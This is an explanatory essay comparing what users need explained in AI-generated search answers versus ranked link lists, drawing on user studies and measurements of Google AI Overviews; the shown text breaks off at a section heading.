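# How generated answers in search change what users need explained, compared with ranked links

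## Ranked links, generated answers and the meaning of "explanation"

A web search engine compares a user's query with an index of pages and returns the ones it estimates to be useful. For most of the web's history, users got a ranked list of links in order of estimated relevance, each with a title and a short extract from the page. Many search engines now also return a generated answer, written in response to the query by a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it). The answer appears above the links, as in Google's AI Overviews, or replaces them, as in AI Mode, Google's chat-style search.

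Generated answers move work from the reader to the search system. With a ranked list, the system picks and orders the pages, and the reader draws a conclusion from them. With a generated answer, the system also selects material from the pages and writes the conclusion. A reader might wonder why one page ranks above another in a list, but has more to question in a generated answer, namely where a sentence came from, whether the linked page supports it, and whether to believe it at all.

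### One question, answered both ways

A user who searches for "How did the Romans tell time at night" might get a ranked list containing a museum's page on sundials, an encyclopedia entry on water clocks, a forum thread and a school worksheet. Perhaps none of the extracts contains the whole answer. The user guesses from the titles and addresses which sites are reliable, opens one or two and works out the answer. Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani (2024), in *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, point out that users form an impression of a page's quality from its title, summary and address before they open it. Search engines also spread the top results over several interpretations of a query, while a system that generates text usually gives one answer.

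A generated answer to the same query might read (in invented wording), "The Romans used water clocks at night, because sundials need daylight. In army camps, soldiers divided the night into four watches." Suppose only the first sentence is followed by a link. Both sentences read equally smoothly, and the user can get what they came for within seconds and leave. A search in which the user opens no result is called a zero-click search. Such searches are hard to interpret from the outside because, as Aliannejadi and colleagues note, people leave such a system both when they have their answer and when they have given up on getting one.

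The featured snippet, which Google introduced in January 2014, was an intermediate step between the ranked list and the generated answer. It is an extract from one page, shown above the ordinary results. Google's *Featured snippets and your website* describes it as a box that reverses the format of a regular result, putting the extract before the link. In a post about the feature, Google stressed that it did not intend snippets to be a sole source of information, and cited an outside test by the firm Stone Temple that found snippets and related formats to be 97.4 percent accurate.

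The Roman query comes from that post, which gives it as an example of a bad snippet. For a while the box suggested sundials, which don't work in the dark. Google explained that the extract answered a similar question, "How did Romans tell time". Many pages discussed sundials and far fewer discussed timekeeping at night, so the system's confidence in a more specific answer was too low to show it. The source page said that Romans used water clocks at night, so a reader who clicked through could have found this. Google later changed the snippet to water clocks.

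A snippet can be the wrong extract for the question, but its words come from a single page, which the reader can open to see them in context. A generated answer may combine several pages and may contain sentences that nobody has published.

Most such answers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches documents relevant to the query and the language model then writes an answer from them. Retrieval gives the model material newer than its training data and gives the system sources to link to, though the answer can still go beyond the retrieved documents. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes a system of this kind, in which a customized Gemini model works with the company's ranking systems and the overview links to supporting pages. AI Mode adds query fan-out, which runs several related searches for a single question, and the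 user may not know about them. In the Roman example, these might be separate searches on sundials, water clocks and military night watches.

### Who meets generated answers, and whether they chose to

In June 2026, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reported over 2.5 billion monthly active users for AI Overviews and over one billion for AI Mode. In March 2025, the company had reported a little over a billion people using AI Overviews, and AI Mode was still an opt-in experiment. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, held in July, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), repeated the one-billion figure for AI Mode and gave no new number for AI Overviews. He also said that the company had joined the two into one search experience. On a phone, a user can now type a follow-up question under an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, which keeps the context of the original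 search.

Google's June post does not define an active user, and because AI Overviews appear without being requested, the 2.5 billion users may well include people who scrolled past them. It is safer to treat the number as a measure of how many people are shown these answers than of how many read or rely on them.

People who open a chatbot choose to consult a language model, whereas people who use Search may be shown generated text without asking for it. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). In Search, AI Overviews appear when Google's systems determine that generated text would be especially helpful. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes them as a core feature that users cannot turn off. After searching, users can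 select the Web filter, which leaves only text links.

This was still the case in late 2026. In October, Corbett (2026) offered two workarounds in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search* but conceded that neither was perfect. In November, Tangermann (2026) cited a New York Times report in the opinion piece *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*. According to the report, schools that banned AI would lose access to Google Search. Google replied that it was giving schools "more choice, not less", and that its AI features would guide students through problems step by step instead of giving them quick answers.

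Search users may see a generated answer above the links without having chosen to consult a model, whereas people who open a chatbot have made that choice and probably have some idea of what it is good for. Search users may also mistake the answer for an extract from a web page, like a featured snippet. Any explanation on the results page therefore also has to work for people who did not ask for a generated answer and may have no interest in how models work.

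### Three things people mean by an explanation

An explanation, in the broad sense, is any information that helps a user understand how a result came about, what supports it or how far to rely on it. An interface can supply one of these and leave out the others.

An explanation can describe how the system produced the result. For the sundial snippet, the explanation is simply that the system matched a neighboring question. Google considered displaying that question, "How did Romans tell time?", above such snippets, and users who saw it could have spotted the problem at once. With a ranked list, users can often work out what the system matched by scanning the results. If every title mentions sundials, the search engine evidently ignored the words "at night". A generated answer gives users less to scan, so Aliannejadi and colleagues describe a substitute in which the system first restates its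 understanding of what the user wants and then explains why its response is relevant. A fuller explanation of the water-clock answer would list the searches the system ran and the pages it fetched, and would distinguish sentences drawn from those pages from any based on the model's training.

A user who asks what supports the answer wants evidence, and usually gets a citation, which is a link attached to a generated answer, or to part of it, as its source. A cited page supports a claim if a reader would find the claim stated or implied there. The page linked after the water-clock sentence supports that sentence if it describes Romans using water clocks after dark. Even a good page would not support it if it covered only sundials. The sentence about army watches has no link, so the user would have to search again to find out whether any page supports it. This problem barely comes up with a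 ranked list, because the search engine adds no statement of its own about the Romans.

A citation may not show where the model got the sentence. The model could have learned about Roman water clocks in training, and the system could then have attached a page that supports the sentence but played no part in producing it. A citation is faithful only if the cited page influenced what the model wrote, and a reader cannot establish this by opening the page, since the page looks the same either way. Aliannejadi and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was unclear which parts of a response came from the cited document and how much the system depended on knowledge stored in the model itself. One alternative they proposed is a response in the form of a search report. For the Roman query, it might begin by mentioning that the search found many pages on ancient timekeeping, then summarize the information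 about the night from two of the more trustworthy ones.

Users also need to know how far they can rely on an answer, which support from a cited page does not settle alone. The page can be mistaken, or it can be right about something other than what the user asked. In the sundial example, Romans did use sundials to tell the time, but the user had asked about timekeeping at night. A helpful explanation would have been that few pages discuss that topic, so the system had little information to use. Google's system had detected this weakness and responded by displaying the near-match.

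Explanations of this sort are usually much more general. Google's help page warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes", and advises users to check important information in more than one place and to ask several versions of their question. Because the warning applies equally to every overview, it doesn't help a user decide whether to believe the one about water clocks. The advice to reword is more useful, because the wording of a question can change the answer, and a user who asks only once has no way to notice. Featured snippets once contradicted each other for "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets", since the system favored pages that matched the slant of the question. In its 2025 account of AI Mode, Google cautioned that asking why an iguana is a good pet and why it isn't might likewise bring different responses.

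### Trust, reliance and why they come apart

Trust is a user's belief that an answer is credible, and reliance is accepting the answer or acting on it. The two usually occur together, but a pupil with a deadline may copy an answer into an essay despite doubting it, and a scholar who believes an answer may still check it before publishing it. Asking participants in an experiment how much they trust an answer therefore does not measure whether they would rely on it.

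Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so people can fail at it by trusting answers too much or too little. Aliannejadi and colleagues hope that explanations will increase users' trust in results and also help them tell good responses from poor ones. These are separate goals, and a hypothetical example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and its designers try two kinds of explanation.

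| What users see | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Appropriate decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| An explanation that makes every answer more convincing | 76 | 18 | 78 |
| An explanation that helps users tell right from wrong | 76 | 4 | 92 |

The last column adds the right answers that users accept to the wrong answers that they reject. The merely convincing explanation raises this total from 70 to 78, but only because most of the answers are right, and users also accept nearly twice as many wrong answers. If only half the answers were right, the same acceptance rates would lower the total from 62.5 to 52.5. The explanation that helps users tell right answers from wrong ones does better in both cases.

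In both of the lower rows, users accept more of the answers they get than they did without an explanation, and they might well report more trust and come back more often. Google wrote in June 2026 that its generative features had made people more satisfied with Search and that people were searching more. Neither finding shows whether users have become better at spotting wrong answers or have stopped looking for them.

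## What users wanted explained when search gave them links

Search engines explained individual links before generated answers arrived. The oldest explanation is the extract under each title, which shows the user's search words in bold. Someone who asks how the Romans told time at night, and sees "Romans" and "time" in bold but never "night", can guess that the results don't cover nighttime. In 2021, Google and Microsoft each added a small icon beside the link, which users could click for more information.

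### What Google and Bing added

Google's About This Result panel opens from three dots next to a result. It dates from February 2021, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now shows why it ranked a specific search result*. That July, Google added reasons for a result's appearance. *Learn more* (Tucker, 2021) gives the example of the query "how to cook fish in the oven". A page may appear because it contains those words or related ones such as "bake" and "recipe", because other sites link to it using similar words, or because it suits the user's language and location. The panel also gives search tips, such as putting quotation marks around a required word or a minus sign before an unwanted one.

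Google uses stock sentences to explain why a result appeared. Its help page lists them, including "These search terms appear in this result" and "Other websites with your search terms link to this result". Google also acknowledges there that a statement may look wrong, for example because the linked page has changed since Google last visited it or because a "related" word has nothing to do with the particular search.

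Such sentences connect a page to a query, but they don't explain why the page ranks above the next one, which probably contains the same words. For a page on sundials, the panel could have accurately listed the words that matched the Roman query without pointing out the word that was missing.

Microsoft Bing (2021) announced Page insights in November 2021 as a way to avoid opening long pages that don't contain what their titles suggest. A user who searches for "Mars mission NASA" can hover over a light bulb beside a link and read a summary of the page. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Bing launched Page insights* reported that the feature was also meant to help users verify a source's relevance. *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (Juneja, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared Bing's panel with Google's and found that both had information about the source. Only Bing's had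 a page preview and related recommendations, and only Google's gave reasons for the result, a link to privacy settings and a way to send feedback.

### Two research methods for explaining a ranking

Researchers have tried to produce more specific explanations, for example by labeling each link with the aspect of the query that its page covers. For the query "badminton", the labels might be "rules", "organization" and "equipment", and a user who wants to buy a racket would know to open the "equipment" link.

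Laksito and Stevenson (2025), in *Generating Search Explanations using Large Language Models*, trained language models to write these labels. They took their training examples from Wikipedia, treating an article's title as the query, a section of the article as the retrieved page and the section's heading as the correct label. On a 0-to-1 measure of words shared with the real headings, a large Llama model scored 0.18 without this training and 0.50 with it. T5, a far smaller model, scored 0.43. It produced its labels in under three minutes, while the Llama model took more than seven hours, a difference that matters because search users will not wait.

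These scores measure how closely a label matches the heading Wikipedia's editors chose, so a model that wrote "gear" where the heading was "equipment" would lose points for a good label. Ordinary web pages are also rarely divided as neatly as encyclopedia sections. Laksito and Stevenson did not test whether the labels help anyone find a page faster.

An aspect label describes the page but doesn't explain its ranking. In a master's thesis, *Investigating the Explainability Potentials of the Deep Relevance Matching Model*, Chios (2020) proposed two displays for explaining a neural network's rankings. One shows how much each query word mattered, and the other shows which passages of the page were relevant. For the Roman query, the first display could have shown that "night" had almost no effect on the ranking.

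### What twelve searchers asked for

All these designs assume that people want explanations. Juneja and colleagues tested this assumption with people who had no technical background. They recruited through two online platforms, Prolific and Upwork, and 86 people completed a screening survey. To qualify, respondents had to be adults in the United States who searched the web every day and had no special knowledge of AI or information retrieval. Those who qualified received a second survey, which described six kinds of search goal and asked them to give examples from their own browsing histories and rate how helpful explanations might be for each goal. The researchers then interviewed twelve of them, six men and six women, for about an hour each in September 2022.

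The interviews opened with warm-up questions, including whether participants had ever come across search explanations. Participants then recalled times when they had questioned their search results. They shared their screens, ran some of their own searches and suggested what else the engine could show them. After that, the interviewer defined a search explanation and gave examples, and the panels from Google and Bing came last. Participants had therefore already met the idea in the survey and the warm-up when they made their suggestions, but the interviewer had not yet defined it.

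Even so, no participant at that stage asked for an explanation of how the engine had chosen its results. Participants said they questioned results that were irrelevant, sexually explicit, sponsored or from sites they did not recognize, and a few wondered about the order. When results were irrelevant, they usually reworded the query. They wanted page previews, longer descriptions, images and signs of credibility, such as familiar logos, visitor numbers, ratings and publication dates. Some of these are explanations in the broad sense, because a publication date, for example, helps a reader decide how far to rely on a page.

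Their ratings look quite different. The table gives them for five of the six goals.

| Search goal | Example | Not helpful | Somewhat helpful | Very helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single, unambiguous answer | Date of the 2022 US midterm elections | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| An answer to an open question | Date ideas in Philadelphia | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Learning about a topic | The Russia-Ukraine war | 0 | 3 | 9 |
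| Advice or instructions | How to bake a chocolate cake | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Finding a product or service | Where to buy a kayak | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The sixth goal was to get a list of websites to explore, and Juneja and colleagues write that a majority of participants found explanations helpful for this goal too. Participants thought an explanation would clutter the page when they wanted a single answer. They wanted reassurance when searching for products and places because they expected to spend money or visit in person, and one mentioned online scams.

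The stakes of a search seem to have mattered at least as much as its type. Looking for blood pressure advice and looking for a cake recipe are both searches for advice, but one participant would "definitely" want to know why a site had appeared in the blood pressure search and didn't care how the engine had picked the recipe.

Participants wanted explanations they could read very quickly and act on. One suggested a button for re-sorting results by distance or price range, and others hoped for help rewording a query. They also wanted to know whether a source was reputable and what viewpoint it represented. One thought an explanation might help them notice that the engine was leaving out a perspective. Another wanted to make sure that the views of whoever was teaching them matched their own, so a viewpoint label could narrow some people's reading rather than broaden it.

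None of the twelve participants had known about the existing panels, although Google had launched its own a year and a half before the interviews and Microsoft ten months before. When they saw the panels, many found the reasons Google gave for its results too obvious to be useful. One said it hardly helped to learn that a result was relevant to a region as broad as the United States. All twelve liked Bing's page preview. Most also valued Google's options for removing a result and sending feedback, and one said that without them Google would seem to be telling users that it knew best. Several complained that the panels were hard to find.

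Twelve interviews can uncover people's reasons but cannot show how common those reasons are. The participants all lived in the United States and spoke English, most were white, and a single researcher conducted and coded all the interviews. The ratings are particularly weak evidence because they appear to come from the survey, which participants completed before the interviewer had explained the concept. Two of the twelve never fully grasped it, and it is easy to call a hypothetical feature helpful. The finding that nobody had noticed the panels is firmer, since it concerns what people had done in their own searches.

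*All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) describes workshops in which members of the public examined ranked results for problems. Before trying the search system, participants said they wanted unbiased results and the ability to understand and customize the ranking. Some also wanted a way to report irrelevant results. But they had come to a workshop on scrutinizing search engines, and the organizers had asked them what mattered in a ranking. People may think about ranking differently when nobody asks them about it, such as when they look up a bus timetable.

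### What people wrongly believe about ranking

Asking people which explanations they want can miss explanations they need. A user who wrongly believes that someone paid for the top result's position has no question to ask, and so won't request the explanation that would correct the mistake.

Many searchers misunderstand how payment affects search results. For *Investigating searchers' mental models to inform search explanations*, Thomas, von Billerbeck and colleagues surveyed more than 400 people and interviewed 11. Participants understood that popularity, wording and personalization affect a ranking, but they knew little about recency or diversity among the results and had incorrect ideas about payment. An older survey, described in The Conversation's *Confusion over Google's paid services could land it in trouble again*, showed more than 1,000 Australians a results page for the query "apple".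 Of these, 36.4 percent thought Apple had paid for the placement of an unpaid result, and two-thirds did not know that Google doesn't sell such placements.

The opposite mistake is to overlook the influence that site owners have without paying Google. They can redesign pages to rank higher, a practice known as search engine optimization. Lewandowski and Schultheiß (2022), in *Public awareness and attitudes towards search engine optimization*, surveyed 2,012 people representative of Germany's online population. Of these, 79 percent knew that companies can pay to appear high on Google's results page, but only 43 percent thought a site could improve its position without paying, and 15 percent could name a way to do it. Google's results page labels advertisements but does not mark results whose owners have optimized them.

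Labels seem to help. Thomas and colleagues found that participants were familiar with the ranking concepts that the results page already showed through "ad" markers and highlighted keywords. They concluded that further annotations might be useful, although their survey cannot establish that the markers taught people anything. An "ad" marker identifies the paid results but does not make clear that nobody paid for the others. People also have to notice it, and only 29 percent of the German respondents could say how Google's paid results differ from the rest.

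Designers also cannot rely on users to know what they are missing. *Misplaced trust?* (2021) notes that people rate their own search skills highly while knowing little about how search engines work or make money. In the Australian survey, 60 percent agreed that Google clearly distinguished the parts of its results page, which is hard to reconcile with their answers about Apple. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports similar confidence in the United Kingdom, where 81 percent of adults surveyed in late 2025 felt able to recognize advertising online.

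### Why a list could manage with so little

Link search worked as well as it did, even though users understood ranking poorly and ignored the explanations on offer, probably because a ranked list supplies much of what a reader needs to judge it. It names the sources, links to the originals and puts the alternatives side by side. Users can compare these, and go back to try the next result if one is irrelevant, without knowing how the engine ordered the pages.

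Interviews for the UK's competition authority support this account. The 58 participants in Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Exploring consumers' search behaviours* (2025) all used AI assistants such as ChatGPT for some searches. Many said that when a search was important, they checked the assistant's output with an ordinary search engine, where they could see and open the sources. A master's student who worried that ChatGPT made up sources used Google to verify them before citing them in essays. Another user felt more in control with Google because he chose which sources to open, whereas ChatGPT combined several for him.

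People may have partly come up with these reasons after the fact. The same research found that habit was the main reason for using a search engine, and it includes a warning that people find it difficult to say why they act as they do. Its sample also left out everyone who had never tried an AI assistant. Still, the student did check, and she needed links to open in order to do so.

The alternatives in a list protect only the people who look at them. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) reports that few users go beyond the results visible when the page first loads, typically six or seven on a desktop screen and fewer on a phone. Advertisements also appear at the top of the page, and Information Matters' *Google search results, they're all the same, right?* (2021) argues that Google profits from users' preference for results near the top.

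The first link is often the best one, and stopping at a page that is good enough saves time, so choosing it is not in itself a sign of misplaced trust. Lewandowski and Schultheiß also review stronger evidence of misplaced trust. In a 2012 survey, 66 percent of American users called search engines a fair and unbiased source of information. In experiments published in 2015, Epstein and Robertson found that the order of results alone could sway people's choice of political candidate, and that even swapping two results could have a considerable effect. So a ranking that people could not explain could still influence them, even when they had the full list with every source named.

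One of Juneja and colleagues' twelve participants said that a site was probably trustworthy because Google had ranked it, but did not know why. Another, discussing searches for a definition, assumed that all of Google's top results would be correct. For such queries, Google often shows a featured snippet, which can be wrong. Juneja and colleagues note that in 2017 Google answered the query "presidents in the klan" with the names of American presidents, although there is no evidence that any president belonged to the Ku Klux Klan. Ten of the participants saw no use for an explanation when a question has a single answer. Generated answers now also give direct answers to open questions and requests for advice, for which all twelve thought an explanation would be at least somewhat helpful.

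## How a generated answer is made and what the reader no longer sees

When someone searches for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", a query from Google's guide for website owners, the system has several steps to complete before the user sees an answer. It has to decide whether to show one, run further searches, fetch pages, choose material from them, write the text and lay it out with links. Google publishes only an outline of these steps, and they may overlap in practice. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from researchers who sent Google thousands of queries and recorded the results.

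### Deciding whether to answer

When a user enters a query, the search engine first decides whether to generate an answer. A ranked list hardly involves such a decision, because almost any query gets links.

Google wrote in 2025 that it shows AI Overviews where they add something to the ordinary results and where it has high confidence in their quality. It tries not to show them for highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, or when the web has little good information on a subject, and it may withhold them for breaking news. The system presumably needs at least a draft to judge a response's quality, so it may decide late in the process whether to show one.

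Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tried to infer from outside Google the rules for when an AI Overview appears. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, they collected the queries trending in the United States in 19 categories and entered them into Google with an automated browser, starting each search with no browsing history. Of 55,393 searches, 13.7 percent returned an AI Overview. The rate was 64.7 percent for questions, defined as queries beginning with one of 15 words such as "how" or "is", and 9.5 percent for everything else. Queries starting with "how" got an answer 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.4 percent for "why" and 47.9 percent for "who". Longer queries also got answers more often, so the lawn query, a nine-word "how" question, is very likely to get one.

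AI Overviews therefore appear most often on open questions, the kind for which the twelve searchers interviewed by Juneja and colleagues said explanations help. The match is rough, because some questions that begin with "how" are simple factual ones, such as "how old is the pope", and the twelve were thinking about explanations of links. Still, under Google's rules, generated text appears mostly on searches where people are likely to have questions about it.

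The overall figure of 13.7 percent is a poor guide to everyday searching, because trending queries are unusual and more than half of these were about sports. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026), *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) and *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) all report higher rates, but they used other kinds of queries in addition to or instead of trending ones.

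| Study | Queries | Date of US searches | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Trending | December 2025 | 8.1% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Chosen to represent ordinary searches | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | Trending | September 2025 | 3% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | General, politics, science and shopping | September 2025 | 65% |
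| Aral and colleagues | Real past queries, two-thirds of them questions | August–September 2025 | 67% |

A query's topic seems to affect whether Google generates an answer less than its policy on sensitive subjects would suggest. Xu and colleagues got an answer for only 7.5 percent of political queries and read this as a sign of Google's caution, but they got one for 26.6 percent of health queries, which are also sensitive. Grossman and colleagues asked what individual members of Congress and losing candidates were known for, and got an answer 93.8 percent of the time. Their queries were full questions about settled facts, while the political queries in Xu and colleagues' study were trending searches, mostly about the news, so the wording and how recent the subject was probably explain much of the difference.

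The rules also change without notice. Aral and colleagues sent Google identical queries in 2024 and 2025, and the share of Covid queries with a generated answer rose from 1 to 66 percent. They link the rise to the change of US administration and its policy on misinformation, but the timing alone can't establish why Google made the change, and the sample had only 74 Covid queries. A reader who gets a generated answer about lawns or Covid may wonder why it is there and whether that means Google is sure of it.

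### Turning one query into several

Query fan-out turns the user's question into several searches that run at the same time. For the lawn question, Google's example searches cover the best herbicides, ways to prevent weeds and how to "remove weeds without chemicals". According to Google's *AI features and your website*, both AI Overviews and AI Mode may use the technique.

With a ranked list, the user rewords the query. A gardener who wants to avoid chemicals looks at the first results, sees that they are all about herbicides and adds "without chemicals" to the query. With fan-out, the model selects which versions of the question to search for. It may include an option the gardener had never considered or miss the one the gardener cares about. Either way, the answer reads as a reply to the original question.

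Fan-out can also be much narrower than the lawn example suggests. Kirsten and colleagues queried Google's Gemini model directly and examined the searches it ran. When they asked about the main goals of the Make America Healthy Again Commission, it searched for the commission's "goals" and then its "objectives", which mean nearly the same thing. A reader who sees only the finished answer can't tell whether the system searched for different aspects of a topic or ran one search twice in different words.

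Some products show users part of this step. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched people use Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, which displayed lines such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while it worked. A line like that can help the user spot a misunderstanding of the request before reading the answer.

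### Fetching the pages

The searches run on Google's index and return a pool of pages that the model can draw on. A ranked list shows such a pool in order and lets the reader inspect every page, while an AI Overview shows only the pages it cites. Because the ordinary links appear just below the overview, a reader might assume that it summarizes them.

An overview often cites websites that are missing from the top ranked links for the same query. Xu and colleagues found that, on average, 29.8 percent of the domains (websites) an overview cited did not appear on the first page of links. Only 31.5 percent were among the top five results. Kirsten and colleagues found that 27 percent of cited domains were missing even from the first 100 results.

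Xu and colleagues conclude that AI Overviews select sources by a different mechanism from Google's ranking. Fan-out is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. A page that ranks first for "remove weeds without chemicals" may not rank at all for the original lawn query, so the same ranking system could produce both sets of pages. Researchers outside Google can't tell which explanation is right because they can't see the extra searches.

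A different set of pages is not necessarily a worse one. Grossman and colleagues compared lists using a measure that runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical) and gives more weight to the top positions. AI Overviews and Google's links scored 0.23, while Google's links and Bing's, compared on a smaller sample of 100 queries, scored 0.14. The results of two search engines can thus differ more than an overview's pages differ from the links below it. But someone who uses Bing knows that it isn't Google, whereas someone who sees an overview and links on the same page may not realize that they draw on different pages.

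Some site owners keep their pages out of the pool. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 popular publishers, including the *New York Times*, the BBC and Reuters, that Gemini never cited. All of them used a setting called Google-Extended, which tells Google not to train Gemini on their pages or base its responses on them. The setting does not apply to AI Overviews, yet sites that used it were also less likely to appear there than in the ordinary results. The reason is unclear. According to Google's current guide, the generative features can display a site only if it is included in them through Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. So the best page on lawn weeds might rank first in the list but be unavailable to the answer above it, and the reader would not be able to tell.

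### Are the cited sources better or worse than the links?

Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews cite more credible sources than the ranked links do. Xu and colleagues scored domains with PC1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Pages cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for first-page links. Aral and colleagues instead found that AI search cited significantly fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than traditional search.

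How citations in generated answers compare with ranked links depends on how many of the links are counted. Xu and colleagues collected about 32 links per results page, and half of them led to platforms where anyone can post, such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with only 14.2 percent of the citations. When they compared the citations with just the links nearest the top, the citations' advantage shrank and then reversed.

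| Links compared with the citations | Average credibility of citations | Average credibility of links | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

Aral and colleagues collected their results through SerpApi, a commercial service. Other researchers who used it got around ten links per page, so Aral and colleagues probably compared the citations with a much shorter list with fewer social media posts. This alone could explain a good part of the disagreement.

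Aral and colleagues also used queries that had little in common with the trending American searches of spring 2026. Most came from older collections of real questions put to Google, Bing and the question-and-answer site Quora, and the researchers ran them as if from 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. Google may have changed how it selects sources since then.

The two teams also measured credibility differently. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that sorts sites into high, medium and low credibility, and merged medium with low. A rise in their "low credibility" group could therefore come mainly from medium-credibility sites. Grossman and colleagues used the same database for queries about politicians, and most of the medium and low sites they found were medium. The two categories together made up 11.4 percent of the rated sources in AI Overviews and 10.6 percent in the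 ordinary results, but low-credibility sites alone made up only 0.5 and 0.2 percent, respectively.

The choice of database cannot fully explain the difference, because Xu and colleagues also tried Media Bias/Fact Check on their own crawl and the citations still scored higher. The domains a database leaves out may matter more. The database that Aral and colleagues used covered only about a fifth of the domains in their results (18.7 percent of those in AI Overviews and 20.8 percent of the others), while PC1 covered 60.4 percent of the citations and 48.6 percent of the links in the crawl. When Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with Burdisso, a measure that estimates reliability from the links between news sites, the ordinary results scored slightly higher, by a tiny margin that could easily be chance. On the pages that both Burdisso and PC1 covered, even PC1 gave the citations an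 advantage of only 0.005. The large gap seems to come from pages outside this overlap, very likely the social media links.

Nobody has yet run both sets of queries on the same day and scored them both ways, which would settle most of the question. For now, whether overviews lead people to more credible sites seems to depend on how those people would otherwise have searched. Someone who opens the top link would, on average, have reached a slightly more credible site than the ones an overview cites, while someone who scrolls through the whole page would have met many sites that are less credible. A site's general reputation is also weak evidence of the quality of any one page.

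Studies also disagree about whether AI Overviews favor popular sites. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews favor the thousand most visited sites and neglect obscure ones. Grossman and colleagues found that they cite popular sites slightly less than the ordinary results do (36.5 percent of sources from the top thousand, against 37.8 percent), and Kirsten and colleagues found a gap in the same direction. The teams used different popularity rankings and different queries.

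### Choosing the passages

Next, the system selects material for the answer from the pages it retrieved. Google says only that its systems review "the specific information" in those pages. A ranked list shows an extract from each page, and the user decides which to open. An overview doesn't show the pages that the system retrieved but didn't use, or the unused parts of the pages it did use. For example, if an article recommends a weedkiller in one paragraph and warns in the next that it harms certain grasses, the answer might include the recommendation and omit the warning.

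Grossman and colleagues recorded a case where the choice went badly wrong. In December 2025, hours before Jake Paul was due to box Anthony Joshua, they searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua", and the AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but the only one that reported this result was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. A reader with a ranked list would have seen the post next to previews of the fight.

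Copilot made a stranger choice when one of the people Seymour and colleagues observed asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. One of the links led to a course on talking to people in distress, in which "thyme" is part of a mnemonic. The links were hidden behind an answer about cooking, so she discovered this only because she opened one. A reader of the lawn answer might want to know what the other pages advised and whether they agreed.

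### Writing the answer

The model now turns the selected material into text. For the lawn, it might write (an invented example), "Pull or spot-treat the weeds, then reseed bare patches in early fall. Mow high, because taller grass shades out new weeds." Each sentence could paraphrase one page, combine several or come from what the model learned in training. Readers of a ranked list don't have to ask which, because all its text about lawns comes from the pages.

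Systems vary widely in how much they rely on memory. In a 2025 comparison of four systems by Kirsten and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could choose whether to search, consulted an average of 0.4 web pages per query. A version of GPT-4o that always searched used 4.1, Gemini 8.5 and AI Overviews 8.6. Just after the boxer Ricky Hatton died, the version that could skip searching reported that he was alive. On most subjects, though, its reliance on memory was hard to notice. It covered 71 percent of the topics that appeared in any system's answers or in the ranked links, compared with 74 percent for AI Overviews.

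For simple facts, AI Overviews may also draw on what the model learned in training. Kirsten and colleagues found that about 15 percent of the overviews they collected had two or fewer links, often for queries like the capital of South Korea. They suggest that the model had already learned the answer. A short list of citations is weak evidence of this, because one page is enough to confirm a capital city. Citations also don't guarantee that the text follows the cited pages. Xu and colleagues found that 11 percent of the factual claims they checked lacked support in those pages.

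A generated answer also replaces the voices of many sources with one. To measure this effect, Aral and colleagues converted each sentence or bullet point of an AI Overview, and each extract in a ranked list, into a set of numbers that represents its meaning. They then averaged the distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of items within each overview or list. The score would be zero if every item meant the same thing. AI Overviews scored lower than ranked lists in every category of query.

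To test whether generated answers were more uniform only because each had a single writer, Aral and colleagues used a program to paraphrase both kinds of text in the same way for a quarter of their sample. The gap in variety grew, and it also persisted when they represented the meanings with a different model. Lower variety isn't always a loss, however. Ten extracts about lawns might include a landscaping company's home page, which adds variety but doesn't help a reader get rid of weeds.

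Kirsten and colleagues counted topics instead and found a much smaller difference. Together, the ranked extracts covered 78 percent of the topics, four points more than AI Overviews, even without the text of the linked pages. Both results can be true if overviews mention most of the same topics in sentences that are more alike.

Ranked lists did better when the query was ambiguous. For "who is john malone at cc", both versions of GPT-4o described a professor, while AI Overviews, Gemini and the links turned up a billionaire businessman. A user who wanted the professor would have noticed the problem, but a user who knew of neither man might not have realized there were two. On contested questions, a generated answer may also favor one side. A third of the AI Overviews that Grossman and colleagues collected for debate questions, such as whether robots should serve in the military, began with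 a yes or a no.

### Putting it on the page

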